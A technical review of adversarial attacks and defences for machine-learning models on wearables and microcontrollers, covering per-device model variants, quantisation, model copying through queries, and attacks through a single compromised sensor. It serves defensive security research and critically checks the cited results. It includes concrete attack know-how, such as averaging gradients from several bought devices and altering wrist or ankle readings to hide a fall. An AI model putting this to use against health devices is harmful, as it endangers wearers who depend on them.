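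Ding and colleagues add artificial images to the training data of each class that the owner wants to protect. All the artificial images for a class produce nearly the same internal representation in the original network, at a point some distance from the real examples. A network trained on the mixture has to learn this irrelevant feature too, which bends its decision boundary in a direction that depends on the chosen point. They trained 50 networks with different points. After each simulated leak, they attacked the remaining candidates using all the leaked versions and deployed the most resistant one.

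Average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.1% to 91.4% for CIFAR-10 but rose from 88.7% to 90.5% for skin lesions, where real training images were scarce. Attacks computed on one version of the sequence fooled another version 19% of the time for CIFAR-10, 13% for skin lesions and 2% for faces.

An attacker who keeps the stolen versions can combine them to succeed much more often. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose with the number of versions combined, and attacks built on the first seven versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Ding and colleagues added a filter that blocks inputs resembling attacks on earlier versions, which cut this rate to 22.5%. That test used a standard attack, so an attacker who knew about the filter might evade it.

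Ding and colleagues explain the accumulation with a linear classifier that takes two numbers as input. An attacker wants inputs of class − to be labeled +, and a version's attackable region contains every class − input that it labels +. If two versions have boundaries that slope in opposite directions and cross in the right place, their regions do not overlap, and no attack on the first works on the second. A third version's region must overlap at least one of these, so its designer can only make the overlap small. In the worked example, the overlap is at most 17% of the attacker's combined region for a sequence of four versions, 32% for six, 37% for eight and 40% for ten. (These values follow from the formula in the appendix and are printed there. The main text gives higher ones for six and eight.) In this construction, the upper bound approaches 50% as the sequence grows, because the third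 version then nearly coincides with the first.

The method assumes that the owner notices each leak. That is reasonable for a server, where logs can reveal an intruder, but nobody notices when a customer opens a watch at home. A wearables manufacturer should therefore assume that each version leaks the day it goes on sale.

The manufacturer could instead sell several versions at once. Suppose the eight CIFAR-10 versions went into equal numbers of devices and attacks transferred between any two of them at the average rate of 19%. An attacker with one device would fool every device of the same version, an eighth of the fleet, and 19% of the attacks would work on the rest. The overall success rate would be about 29%, compared with 100% for identical copies. But an attacker who bought devices at random would own all eight versions after about 22 purchases on average, which would inconvenience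 a hobbyist but not a criminal group with a budget. The attacker would not need to know which version a victim had, since about 90% of the combined attacks in the experiment fooled every version they were built on.

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) replace a pool of models after a fixed number of queries, so they don't need to detect leaks. They note that variants made from one base model usually share many adversarial examples, so they retrain each variant on differently transformed images and train some of them adversarially. With a limit of a million queries per pool, the watch would need a new pool every 22 days.

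### Altering the weights for each user

A vendor whose app has millions of users can't train a new network for each download. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeilNN, which alters a single trained network separately for each user. It inserts groups of neurons whose outputs cancel out, perturbs the weights, and splits, merges or adds layers. The extra neurons and rearranged layers are designed to leave the network's answers unchanged, so the perturbed weights must cause most of the difference in behaviour between devices.

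VeilNN stopped 49.19% of cross-device attacks on average, so just over half still succeeded. The rate ranged from 43.74% for PGD to 57.71% for FGSM. The paper's conclusion calls the 49.19% a reduction in attack success, which is accurate only if every attack succeeds without the defence. If 90% had succeeded before, the drop to 50.81% would be a reduction of about 39 percentage points.

Adversarial training stopped none of the attacks in the same comparison, because every device ran the same adversarially trained network and whatever fooled the attacker's copy also fooled the others. The score of exactly zero at every budget suggests that Zhang and colleagues counted only attacks that had already fooled the first device. If so, an undefended fleet would score 100% attack success, and the wording of their conclusion would be correct. Adversarial training may still have made the first device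 harder to fool, but such a count would hide that benefit. A manufacturer could adversarially train the original network and then vary it for each user, but neither this paper nor its companion below tests the combination.

A network with random layers, which responds differently each time, stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times. Plain retraining with different settings came much closer to VeilNN, stopping 44.29% of attacks at the smallest budget and 29.83% at the largest, compared with 56.92% and 35.29% for VeilNN. The paper's headline claim is an improvement of more than 33.16% over existing defences, but VeilNN's lead over retraining was 12.6 and 5.5 percentage points at those budgets. VeilNN's main advantage is that it avoids retraining.

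*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes BMO, a companion method from the same group that changes only the weights. BMO splits each row of a layer's weights into a length and a direction, adds noise to the largest entries of the direction, and then restores the length. For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If noise changes the direction to (0.7, 0.7), rescaling to length 5 gives the new row (3.54, 3.54). In the paper's tests, adding noise to the directions stopped 45% of attacks on average, compared with 13% for the lengths.

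| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong label | Only the label the attacker chose |
| Attacks stopped, average | 49.19% | 68.68% (60.98% at the recommended noise) |
| Best rival method in the comparison | Retraining, 30% to 44% | 22.32%, with retraining left out |
| Success from one device to others, at similar noise settings | 45.51% | 24.04% |
| Success for an attacker with the original network | 80.03% | At least 54.01%, even at the strongest noise |
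| Accuracy lost on ordinary images | 3.29% | 1.08% |

BMO looks better in every row, but most of the rows can't be compared directly because the two papers count stopped attacks differently, as the first row shows. BMO counts an attack as stopped if the attacker wants "sitting" and the altered network outputs "standing". In the wearable experiments, targeted attacks often failed where untargeted ones succeeded, so the same defence could score very differently under the two rules. BMO's comparison also leaves out retraining, which was the strongest rival defence in VeilNN's comparison. Against a stronger attack, BMO stopped between 35% and 61% of attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, with an accuracy loss of about 3% or less.

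### The original model and the attacker who buys several devices

For both methods, the original network is a much better surrogate than another user's altered copy. The model of shared gradients from the previous section explains this if the original network contributes the shared fraction *r* of each gradient's squared length and the alterations contribute the rest. The gradients of two devices then have a cosine of *r*, while the gradients of the original and a device have a cosine of √*r*. With *r* = 0.5, these are 0.50 and 0.71.

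If an attacker averages gradients from several devices at *r* = 0.5, the average has a cosine of 0.63 with a new device's gradient when four devices are used and 0.67 when ten are. Someone who buys ten units therefore comes close to having the original. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) calls this a collusion attack, as distinct from a replication attack, which uses a single copy.

This simple model predicts that attacks should work equally well in both directions between a device and the original, but for VeilNN the success rates were 41.61% from a device to the original and 80.03% from the original to a device. The alterations may also have made the networks easier to fool in general.

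VeilNN rearranges layers partly to stop an attacker from comparing weights across devices and reconstructing the original model. This makes it hard to average weights, but an attacker can average gradients without matching up any weights. The networks all take the same input, so their gradients with respect to that input have the same dimensions whatever their internal structure.

Zhang and colleagues recognise in the BMO paper that an attacker might collect many devices, and they represent this attacker as one who has the original model. This is a useful worst case, but it does not show how quickly the attacker's success rises with the second, fifth or tenth device bought. A manufacturer needs to know this to judge how much an attack would cost.

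The original network must therefore never reach a customer. The manufacturer has to build each variant on its own servers and send each device a separate file. Sending every device the same network, along with a random number from which to create its own variant, would save bandwidth, but anyone who intercepted the download would have the original. If older units already run the original, altering it in the next update is too late, because attackers may have saved the old software. The manufacturer would first have to train a new original, ideally one that differs from the old in the way Ding and colleagues propose.

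### Validation, updates and medical approval

A manufacturer with one model tests it once, but if each device has a different model, the fleet's average accuracy gives little information about a particular customer's device. Ding and colleagues' 50 skin-lesion networks had an average accuracy of 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If accuracy across a fleet of 100,000 devices varied by the same amount and followed a normal distribution, about 2,300 devices would be less than 89.5% accurate.

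Song and colleagues let a new variant into service only if its validation accuracy meets the manufacturer's requirement. For a fall detector, the manufacturer would need separate limits for missed falls and false alarms. Testing many variants on stored recordings takes little work, but the recordings have to include enough falls. A variant that misses 2% of falls has a 13% chance of catching all of 100 recorded falls. With 300 recorded falls, the chance drops to 0.2%, but if all 100,000 variants in a fleet had this fault, about 230 would still pass.

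Small losses in accuracy also add up to many mistakes. If VeilNN's average loss of 3.29% were in percentage points and carried over to the watch, it would cause about 1,500 more mistakes a day. BMO's loss of 1.08 points would cause about 490 more.

To investigate a complaint, the manufacturer needs the exact model that the customer's device was running. If the manufacturer's servers create the variants, it can keep the random seed for each one and rebuild the variant when needed. However, anyone who stole the seeds along with the original model could attack every device directly. If the device retrains itself, as in Song and colleagues' design, it has to keep or report each model it uses, and reporting a model exposes it to interception. Personalised models have the same traceability problem.

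Using different models is harder for medical devices, because the evidence for approval normally comes from tests of a specific model. A manufacturer could submit a small, fixed set of variants and test each one fully. This would be easier for a regulator to assess, but an attacker can collect a small set, as the example with eight versions showed. Alternatively, the manufacturer could submit the procedure that creates variants and the test that each variant must pass. This would allow unlimited variety, but the regulator would have to be confident that the test catches every unsafe variant, including those that fail for groups of patients who are rare in the recordings. A clinical trial of each variant would not be feasible for a large fleet.

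Continual retraining makes this even harder, because the device would change its decisions after approval without the manufacturer reviewing them. For medical use, model variants that the manufacturer creates, tests and signs before delivery seem more realistic than retraining on the device, and they use less battery power.

### A test on sensor data

No published experiment seems to have measured how well attacks transfer between wearables whose models were deliberately varied. The defense could work better or worse on sensor data than on images. An accelerometer window has 384 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so there may be fewer directions in which the models' weaknesses can differ, but an attacker also has fewer numbers to change.

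An experimenter could start with one convolutional network trained on MHEALTH and make 20 variants of it by each of four methods: training from scratch, retraining from altered weights, BMO's noise, and Ding and colleagues' artificial data. The experimenter could also personalise 20 copies of the network to test whether adapting a model to its wearer already provides enough variety. For each method, the experimenter would compute attacks on one, two, five and ten variants and on the original, then test them on variants the attacker does not hold. Attacks with budgets below 0.1 would be the most informative.

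The experimenter should count any wrong label as a successful attack and include a control with random changes of the same size. The results should also include how many attacks fooled the attacker's own devices, so that they show when a more robust network stopped an attack at that first step. They should also include the worst variant's accuracy on unaltered recordings. The experiment needs only public data and an ordinary graphics card, since none of the 100 networks would be large.

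## Measurements on microcontrollers: quantised models and model copying

Most models on small devices differ from the networks their developers trained. Training software usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes up too much room on a microcontroller. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three typical boards with 340 KB to 1 MB of working memory and 1 or 2 MB of storage. Manufacturers therefore quantise the network, usually to 8-bit integers, which cuts the space for its weights by three-quarters. An attacker who computes adversarial inputs on a full-precision copy is then using a slightly different model from the one on the device. This difference adds no expense for the manufacturer, so it would be a convenient defence if it worked.

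### Rounding to 256 levels

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values. To store accelerometer readings scaled from −1 to 1, the software can divide each reading *x* by a step size *s* of 1/128, or about 0.0078, and round to the nearest integer:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x / s)$$

A reading of 0.500 becomes 64. If an attacker raises it to 0.503, *x*/*s* is 64.4, which still rounds to 64, so the change disappears. But if the reading was already 0.503 and the attacker raises it to 0.504, *x*/*s* passes 64.5 and the result is 65. The network then receives a change almost eight times as large as the 0.001 the attacker added. The software may also round the weights and the outputs of each layer (the activations), so changes can disappear or grow in the same way deeper in the network.

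Rounding has little effect on large changes because it shifts a reading by at most half a step, or 0.0039, which is 4% of the smallest budget in the wearable transfer study.

Rounding also turns the network's output into a staircase, with zero slope almost everywhere and an undefined slope at the jumps. An attacker might try to estimate the gradient by nudging a reading up and down by 0.001 and comparing the outputs. At 0.500, both nudged readings round to 64, so the estimate is zero. At 0.504, they round to 64 and 65, and the estimate is about four times too steep. This is gradient masking, in which the attack gets no useful direction even though a harmful change exists nearby. A full-precision surrogate avoids this problem because its output has no such jumps. If an attack on the surrogate raises the reading from 0.5 to 0.6, the stored value on the device still rises by 13 steps.

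### One to four bits

The theory did not settle whether very low precision behaves differently. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained networks with one to four bits per weight on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Rounding only the weights did not change robustness, but when they also rounded the activations, the result depended on the attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each attack computed directly on the network it targets.

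| Attack | 32 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |

ZOO, which estimates the gradient from tiny changes to the input, as in the example above, mostly failed. SPSA also estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, but its method copes better with a jagged function. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a substitute gradient that treats the staircase as a slope. Both SPSA and Carlini-Wagner reduced the 2-bit network's accuracy to 6% or less, while a designer who had tested it only with ZOO would have reported 83%. The 1-bit network was somewhat harder to fool but 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

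Attacks computed on a network of one precision transferred poorly to networks of another, and the cosine similarities between the networks' gradients were close to zero. Bernhard and colleagues attribute this to rounding, but they trained a separate network for each precision, which may explain part of the result. Measuring transfer between two separately trained full-precision networks would have shown how much.

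Bernhard and colleagues then combined the full-precision network with the four low-precision ones. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble answered only if at least four of the five networks agreed. It answered for 87% of ordinary images and was right on 90% of those. At the same 13% refusal rate, a watch that classifies 45,000 windows a day would leave about 5,900 unlabelled. When the attacker used the full-precision network as the surrogate, the ensemble rejected or withstood 60% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 44% of BIM examples. Bernhard and colleagues accept that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. EMPIR, a similar ensemble, failed against such an attacker when Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it.

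### Eight and sixteen bits

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested microcontroller networks at the higher precisions in common use, 8 and 16 bits. The tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, detecting whether a photograph contained a person, and recognising diseases of coffee plants. They made each quantised network by rounding a trained full-precision one, so the versions differed only in precision. Rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each task.

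The next table shows how attacks computed on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network transferred to its quantised versions. The second column is the attack's *l*2 size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image.

| Attack | Change per number | 32-bit accuracy | 16-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0014 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, *l*2 | 0.0014 | 0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
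| AutoAttack | 0.0031 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, *l*∞ | 0.0047 | 0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The last two attacks transferred almost completely to the quantised networks, although Costa and Pinto conclude that adversarial examples transfer poorly to such networks. When image values from 0 to 1 are rounded to 8 bits, the steps are 1/255 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.002 (half a step) to a value that was exactly on a step. The typical change is smaller than this for DeepFool and the *l*2 attack, and larger for the other two.

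The size of an attack's changes only partly explains how much of its effect survives quantisation. DeepFool already lost much of its effect at 16 bits, although a 16-bit step is far too small to erase these changes. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so even a slight shift of the boundary can make the attack fail. The Boundary Attack also ends close to the boundary, and it left the 8-bit network with 69.7% accuracy even though its changes were slightly larger than AutoAttack's. As in the wearable tests, attacks that minimise the change are a poor measure of a product's safety.

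Comparing direct and transferred attacks on the same 8-bit network clearly shows gradient masking. Attacks computed on a surrogate are normally weaker than direct ones, but in Costa and Pinto's tests, ZOO and the *l*∞ form of Square Attack were both stronger when transferred from the full-precision version. ZOO had no effect when run directly on the 8-bit network, leaving accuracy at 87.5%, but the transferred attack reduced accuracy to 39.6%. With Square Attack, a random search guided by the network's scores, accuracy was 82.3% under the direct attack and 29.9% under the transferred one.

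This also casts doubt on their conclusion that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary Attack needed an average *l*2 change of 1.38 on the 8-bit network and only 0.19 on the full-precision one. But AutoAttack's transferred changes averaged 0.17 and fooled the same 8-bit network on most images. For those images, the boundary was much closer than 1.38, and the Boundary Attack failed to find it.

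The gradient measurements are equally hard to reconcile with the attack results. Costa and Pinto report a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and quantised networks for CIFAR-10 and person detection, and 0.99 for coffee plants. According to the gradient formula, attacks should not transfer in the first two cases, yet AutoAttack transferred nearly as well there as on coffee plants.

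### Defences on a quantised network, and what they cost

Costa and Pinto also tested whether defences designed for full-precision networks still work after quantisation. They retrained each full-precision network with the defence, quantised it, and tested the quantised network on new attacks made against the retrained full-precision version. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network.

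| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner, *l*∞ | *l*2 size of the Carlini-Wagner change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 0.26 |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 0.26 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 85.6% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| PGD adversarial | 81.8% | 73.2% | 18.0% | 0.66 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial | 81.3% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 0.65 |

Adversarial training with PGD still protected the network after quantisation. The network withstood most of AutoAttack's very small changes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes 2.5 times as large as for an ordinary network. Sinkhorn adversarial training, a variant that draws the network's internal representations of clean and altered images closer together, gave almost the same result. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, did well against AutoAttack,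 but the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the distilled network with changes no larger than it needed for an ordinary one. Distillation probably hid the gradient from AutoAttack without moving the decision boundary.

Ensemble adversarial training gave no protection here, but the test was unusually harsh. The surrogate was the defended network itself at higher precision, whereas the method is designed to stop attacks crafted on independently trained models. An outsider would have this surrogate only if the manufacturer leaked or published the full-precision file.

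These training methods add no memory or delay on the device, because the finished network has the same size and structure, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. PGD training lowered the 8-bit person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 78.5%, a loss of 12.5 points, which is close to the 13.2 points lost in the first wearable test. The loss on coffee plants was only one point.

Methods that clean or check the input need extra computation for every prediction. Feature squeezing, the rounding and smoothing check described earlier, has to run the network at least twice. PixelDefend rebuilds the image with a second network that grows with the size of the image, and Costa and Pinto tested it only on the small CIFAR-10 images because of hardware limits. Both kinds of cleaning worked well on small changes but badly on large ones. The good results apply only to an attacker who is unaware of the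 cleaning, because all the adversarial examples came from undefended networks. Huckelberry and colleagues call the efficiency of such methods on very small devices an open question.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the memory problem. A network with 200,000 weights takes up 200 KB at 8 bits per weight. The five-network ensemble by Bernhard and colleagues stores each weight at 32, 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, or 42 bits in all, so it would need 1.05 MB, more than the smallest of the three boards can store. Twenty retrained variants at 8 bits would need 4 MB, twice the storage of the largest board.

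In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) timed predictions on three commercial boards. Their totals imply that the slowest board needed about a quarter of a second for each CIFAR-10 image. At that speed, an ensemble of five networks would take 1.2 seconds, which is almost all the time a watch has before its next window arrives. A smoothed prediction with 100 noisy copies would take 24 seconds. A network for accelerometer windows would probably be smaller and faster.

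### Copying a model through its answers

Huckelberry and colleagues took these timings to estimate how long someone would need to copy a model. They assume an attacker who has physical access to a device for a limited time, can feed it chosen inputs in place of the sensor's, and sees only the label it returns. The attacker does not know the network's structure or weights, but has a large set of unlabelled images of the right kind. The wearable transfer study allowed for this kind of attack, called model extraction, but did not test it.

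The targets were networks for CIFAR-10 and for person detection. The attacker collected 50,000 labels from the target and used them to train a larger, publicly available network as a surrogate. For the 8-bit CIFAR-10 target, the surrogates gave the same label as the target on 82.7% to 83.8% of test images. A PGD attack computed on a surrogate, with a budget of 8/255, reduced the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. This budget equals eight rounding steps, so the changes were too large for quantisation to erase.

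Collecting the labels would take an estimated 3.4 hours on the slowest board and half an hour on the fastest, where the camera's limit of 30 frames per second restricted the speed. Square Attack would take 68 to 136 hours on the slowest board, depending on the version, and it also needs the network's confidence scores, which small devices rarely expose.

On person detection, the transferred attacks lowered the 8-bit target's accuracy by at most 12.7 points, probably because the surrogates in the copying experiment were poor, with accuracies of 70% to 72% against the target's 85.6%. Huckelberry and colleagues instead suggest that a network with only two labels has a simpler decision boundary, so an input must change more to cross it. But Costa and Pinto's transferred AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit network for the same task from 91.0% to 2.2% while changing each value in the image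 by less than 0.005, so the boundary was evidently close. The maker of a fall detector should not assume that having two labels makes it safe.

### Is the weakness specific to quantised hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that their attack exploits vulnerabilities specific to quantised hardware. They ran the same attack on full-precision versions of both networks as well. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The last two rows show direct attacks by Costa and Pinto, which Huckelberry and colleagues use for comparison.

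| Task and attack | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, copying then PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, copying then FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Person detection, copying then PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detection, copying then FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack (*l*∞) | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |

The copying attack did about the same damage at both precisions. The largest difference is 2.7 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test images. In one of the four pairs, the full-precision network lost more. Elsewhere, Huckelberry and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 examples transferred equally well to both versions.

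The direct attacks did worse on the quantised network than at full precision because of gradient masking, so the copying attack ranks above them on the quantised network and below them at full precision. This ranking is only approximate, because Square Attack had a budget of about 0.01 and the copying attack had one of 0.03. The results support the narrower conclusion that quantisation hinders some attacks that work directly on the device, but an attacker can avoid this obstacle by copying the model first.

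### What copying means for private data

Copying weakens the case for keeping training data private, because the attacker can get labels from the device, though not inputs. In this experiment, the attacker drew all the inputs from the target's training dataset (for CIFAR-10, the whole training set of 50,000 images), so the manufacturer kept only the labels secret.

The CIFAR-10 surrogates also matched the true labels about as often as they matched the target's. One was 84.4% accurate, while the target was 84.3% accurate. The surrogates had learned the task more than the target's mistakes, so one trained on the dataset's public labels, without querying the target, might have served the attacker equally well. Huckelberry and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the experiment does not show how much the queries added.

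An attacker can easily obtain a wearable's inputs in some form. A watch that labels a window every 1.28 seconds gives 50,000 labels in about 18 hours of ordinary use, so its manufacturer could hardly limit the number of queries without disabling the product. Hiding the confidence scores would not help either, since the copying needed only labels. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues suggest encrypting a device's outputs as a first defence. That would stop someone who intercepts the radio link, but not an attacker who owns the watch and can read the label on its screen.

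Some activity models did so badly on new people that one wearer's movements may still be a poor basis for copying a model that serves everyone. An experimenter could test this with the public datasets by copying a model trained on some of MHEALTH's users. The queries would come first from those users' recordings, then from one other person's, and finally from a different dataset with the same sensor position. Each surrogate would need a comparison model trained on the same recordings with their own labels. If other people's recordings produced a surrogate nearly as effective as the one produced from the training data, keeping that data private would do little to protect any product an attacker can buy.

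The attacker also learns only about the model that answers the queries. If the manufacturer has personalised the models, the attacker must query the victim's own watch or rely on adversarial inputs made using a copy of another watch's model also working on the victim's.

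## Experiments with partly compromised sensors and physical signals

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker could change every number the model read and could see the whole window before choosing the changes. Many real systems would not allow this. If a monitoring system combines devices on the chest, wrist and ankle, an attacker who breaks into one device controls only its readings. The attacker must also alter those readings as they arrive, and the altered readings must be physically possible and consistent with those from the other devices.

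### Less control and less time

The linear detector from the theory section gives a rough estimate of how much partial control limits an attacker. If the compromised device carries a share *s* of the total absolute weight, a sign attack needs a budget 1/*s* times as large as it would with control of every sensor. In the MHEALTH recordings, the ankle device supplies 9 of the 23 readings taken at each moment. If all the weights were equal, an attacker who controlled only that device would need about 2.6 times the full-control budget, and one who controlled only a single three-axis accelerometer would need about 7.7 times that budget.

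FGSM and BIM also use the gradient for a complete window, but on a live stream the attacker has to send the first altered reading before the sensor has produced the last reading in the window. The attacker can instead prepare a fixed change in advance or train a network that calculates each change from the readings so far.

Most query attacks are too slow to run live. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues timed several attacks on a model that recognises activities from Wi-Fi signals. FGSM took 4.4 milliseconds, PGD took 80 milliseconds, Square Attack took 242 milliseconds and HopSkipJump took 37.2 seconds. In that time, the watch in the earlier examples would classify another 29 windows. An attacker could still use a slow method to prepare a fixed change beforehand.

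### One compromised ankle device

In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) trained a recurrent network on ten-second windows of MHEALTH data from all three devices. They then simulated an attacker who had broken into the ankle devices of two people whose recordings had been left out of training. The attacker could read and change the ankle values but had no access to the chest and wrist values. The attacker also knew the network, so this was a white-box attack on part of the input.

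To prepare the attack, the attacker collects ankle readings from the victims and uses an estimator trained on other people's data to guess what the chest and wrist devices would have reported at the same moments. The attacker then trains another network, the generator, to alter the ankle readings so that the target gives the label the attacker wants. During the attack, the generator needs only the ankle readings and produces the changes immediately.

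In the most favourable case for the attacker, the generator trained on the victims' real chest and wrist readings instead of estimates. It produced the desired label more than half the time for every pair of activities, and always succeeded in making arm raising look like knee bending. The success rate fell when the attacker used an estimator trained on five people, and fell further when the estimator was trained on only three. With three, most attempts to make arm raising look like jogging or jumping failed. Attempts to make it look like walking still usually worked, because the ankle readings had the most influence on that label.

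The ankle was a good device for the attacker to control. A model that used only the ankle device recognised 88% of standing windows and at least 93% of windows for every other activity, while models for the wrist or chest alone did much worse on some activities. For most activities, the 3,072 windows per person seem to overlap almost completely and come from about a minute of recording, so each success rate is based on only about two minutes of movement. Kurniawan and colleagues leave attacks with an inaccurate copy of the target model to future work.

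*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, limits the attacker to controlling a single sensor, such as the accelerometer in the wrist device. It reports that white-box attacks on MHEALTH produced the attacker's chosen label 96.46% of the time, with rates ranging from 91.00% for the wrist magnetometer to 99.83% for the ankle accelerometer.

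These attacks could change each reading by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preprint calls the changes stealthy because their average *l*2 size, 23.1, is 1.7% of a data range of 1,359.75, but data scaled from 0 to 1 cannot have that range. If the *l*2 size refers to the scaled data, it corresponds to a change of about 0.6 in each of the 1,500 values in a three-axis window, which is the maximum allowed.

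The preprint also reports "cross-sensor" transfer of 28% to 42%, but these figures apply only to sensors of the same type, such as two accelerometers. Between different types, transfer was about 3%. These tests applied a change computed for one sensor to another sensor feeding the same model, so they do not measure transfer from a surrogate model. They also only weakly support the preprint's suggestion that redundant sensors would help, because an attacker who controls the wrist accelerometer can compute a change for that sensor, and such attacks succeeded 99.50% of the time. The preprint gives the model's ordinary accuracy as 94.3% in one place and 98.22% in another, which is another reason to treat its numbers as provisional.

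### A separate vote for each device

When one network takes readings from all the devices, altered ankle readings can outweigh unaltered readings from the chest and wrist. A designer could instead give each device its own model and take a majority vote. An attacker who controls one device then controls at most one vote, and the result is correct whenever the other two models are both right. Voting among models that share one input does not limit the attacker in this way, because altering that input can affect every vote.

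The results of the single-device models tested by Kurniawan and colleagues show how often that would happen. The last column gives the possible range for the share of windows that the wrist and chest models both get right.

| Activity | Wrist model right | Chest model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Climbing stairs | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Running | 99% | 89% | 88–89% |
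| Walking | 53% | 98% | 51–53% |
| Standing | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Knee bending | 80% | 66% | 46–66% |

A vote would therefore protect the label "lying down" well against a compromised ankle device, but would protect "standing" only about half the time. When one of the uncompromised models is wrong, the attacker can add the ankle's vote to the wrong label. The attacker cannot force just any label, because one of the uncompromised models must also output it by mistake.

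### When the wrist contradicts the chest

A system with redundant sensors can also check whether their readings are physically consistent. Suppose someone wears accelerometers on the chest and wrist, and an attacker who controls the wrist device wants to hide a fall. The table shows the total acceleration each device might report.

| Moment | Chest | Wrist, as altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 1.0 g | 1.0 g |
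| Dropping | 0.3 g | 1.0 g |
| Hitting the floor | 3.5 g | 1.0 g |
| Lying still | 1.0 g | 1.0 g |

A wrist can hardly stay at a steady 1 g while the body falls and hits the floor, so the system can raise an alarm if the chest readings change sharply and the wrist readings do not. The reverse pattern is less suspicious. If the wrist sensor reads 0.3 g and then 3.5 g while the chest sensor stays at 1 g, the wearer may have let an arm drop onto a table.

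With only two devices, the check cannot identify which one is sending false data, so the designer has to decide how the system responds to a contradiction. If the system calls for help when either device reports a fall, the attacker can cause false alarms but cannot hide a fall that the chest device detects. If it calls only when both report a fall, the attacker can hide every fall. A third device could resolve the contradiction.

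*Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a learned version of this check for the three MHEALTH devices. The software uses a network that still works when some inputs are missing, and runs it once with all the devices and once with each device left out. For example, it flags the ankle device if a label's probability is high with that device included and much lower without it.

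In tests on stored recordings, the check missed fewer than 3% of successful attacks and flagged no more than 6% of clean windows. On the watch that classifies 45,000 windows a day, a 6% false alarm rate would produce 2,700 false alarms daily. The software also identified the compromised device with an average recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.72, so about 28% of the devices it flagged were not compromised.

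According to the preprint, an attacker cannot avoid the inconsistency, because the attack works only if the compromised device changes the answer. This argument is sound when the honest devices clearly favour the true label. But the tests used attacks designed only to change the network's answer with all devices present. An adaptive attacker could push the probability just far enough to change the label, which would reduce the gap the check detects.

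### Sensor criticality

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, use the same kind of network to measure how much a system depends on one group of sensors. Let *D*ᵢ be the set of windows that truly show activity *i*, and let *Y*ⱼ(*d*; without *g*) be the probability that the network gives to activity *j* for window *d* when the sensors in group *g* are missing. The criticality of the group for these two activities is the average

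$$C_g(i,j) = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{d \in D_i} Y_j(d;\ \text{without } g)$$

A value near 1 means that, without those sensors, the network can no longer rule out *j* when the wearer is doing *i*. All but a few pairs of activities on MHEALTH scored close to zero.

| True activity | Possible confusion | Missing device | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm raising | Standing | Wrist | 0.99 |
| Sitting | Standing | Wrist | 0.97 |
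| Walking | Climbing stairs | Ankle | 0.91 |
| Climbing stairs | Walking | Ankle | 0.21 |
| Arm raising | Knee bending | Ankle | 0.00 |

Under the design rule, the designer lists the pairs of activities that the system must tell apart, then the groups of sensors that one attacker might compromise together, for example because they run the same operating system. The designer then calculates each group's criticality for each pair, adds sensors wherever it is too high, and repeats the calculation.

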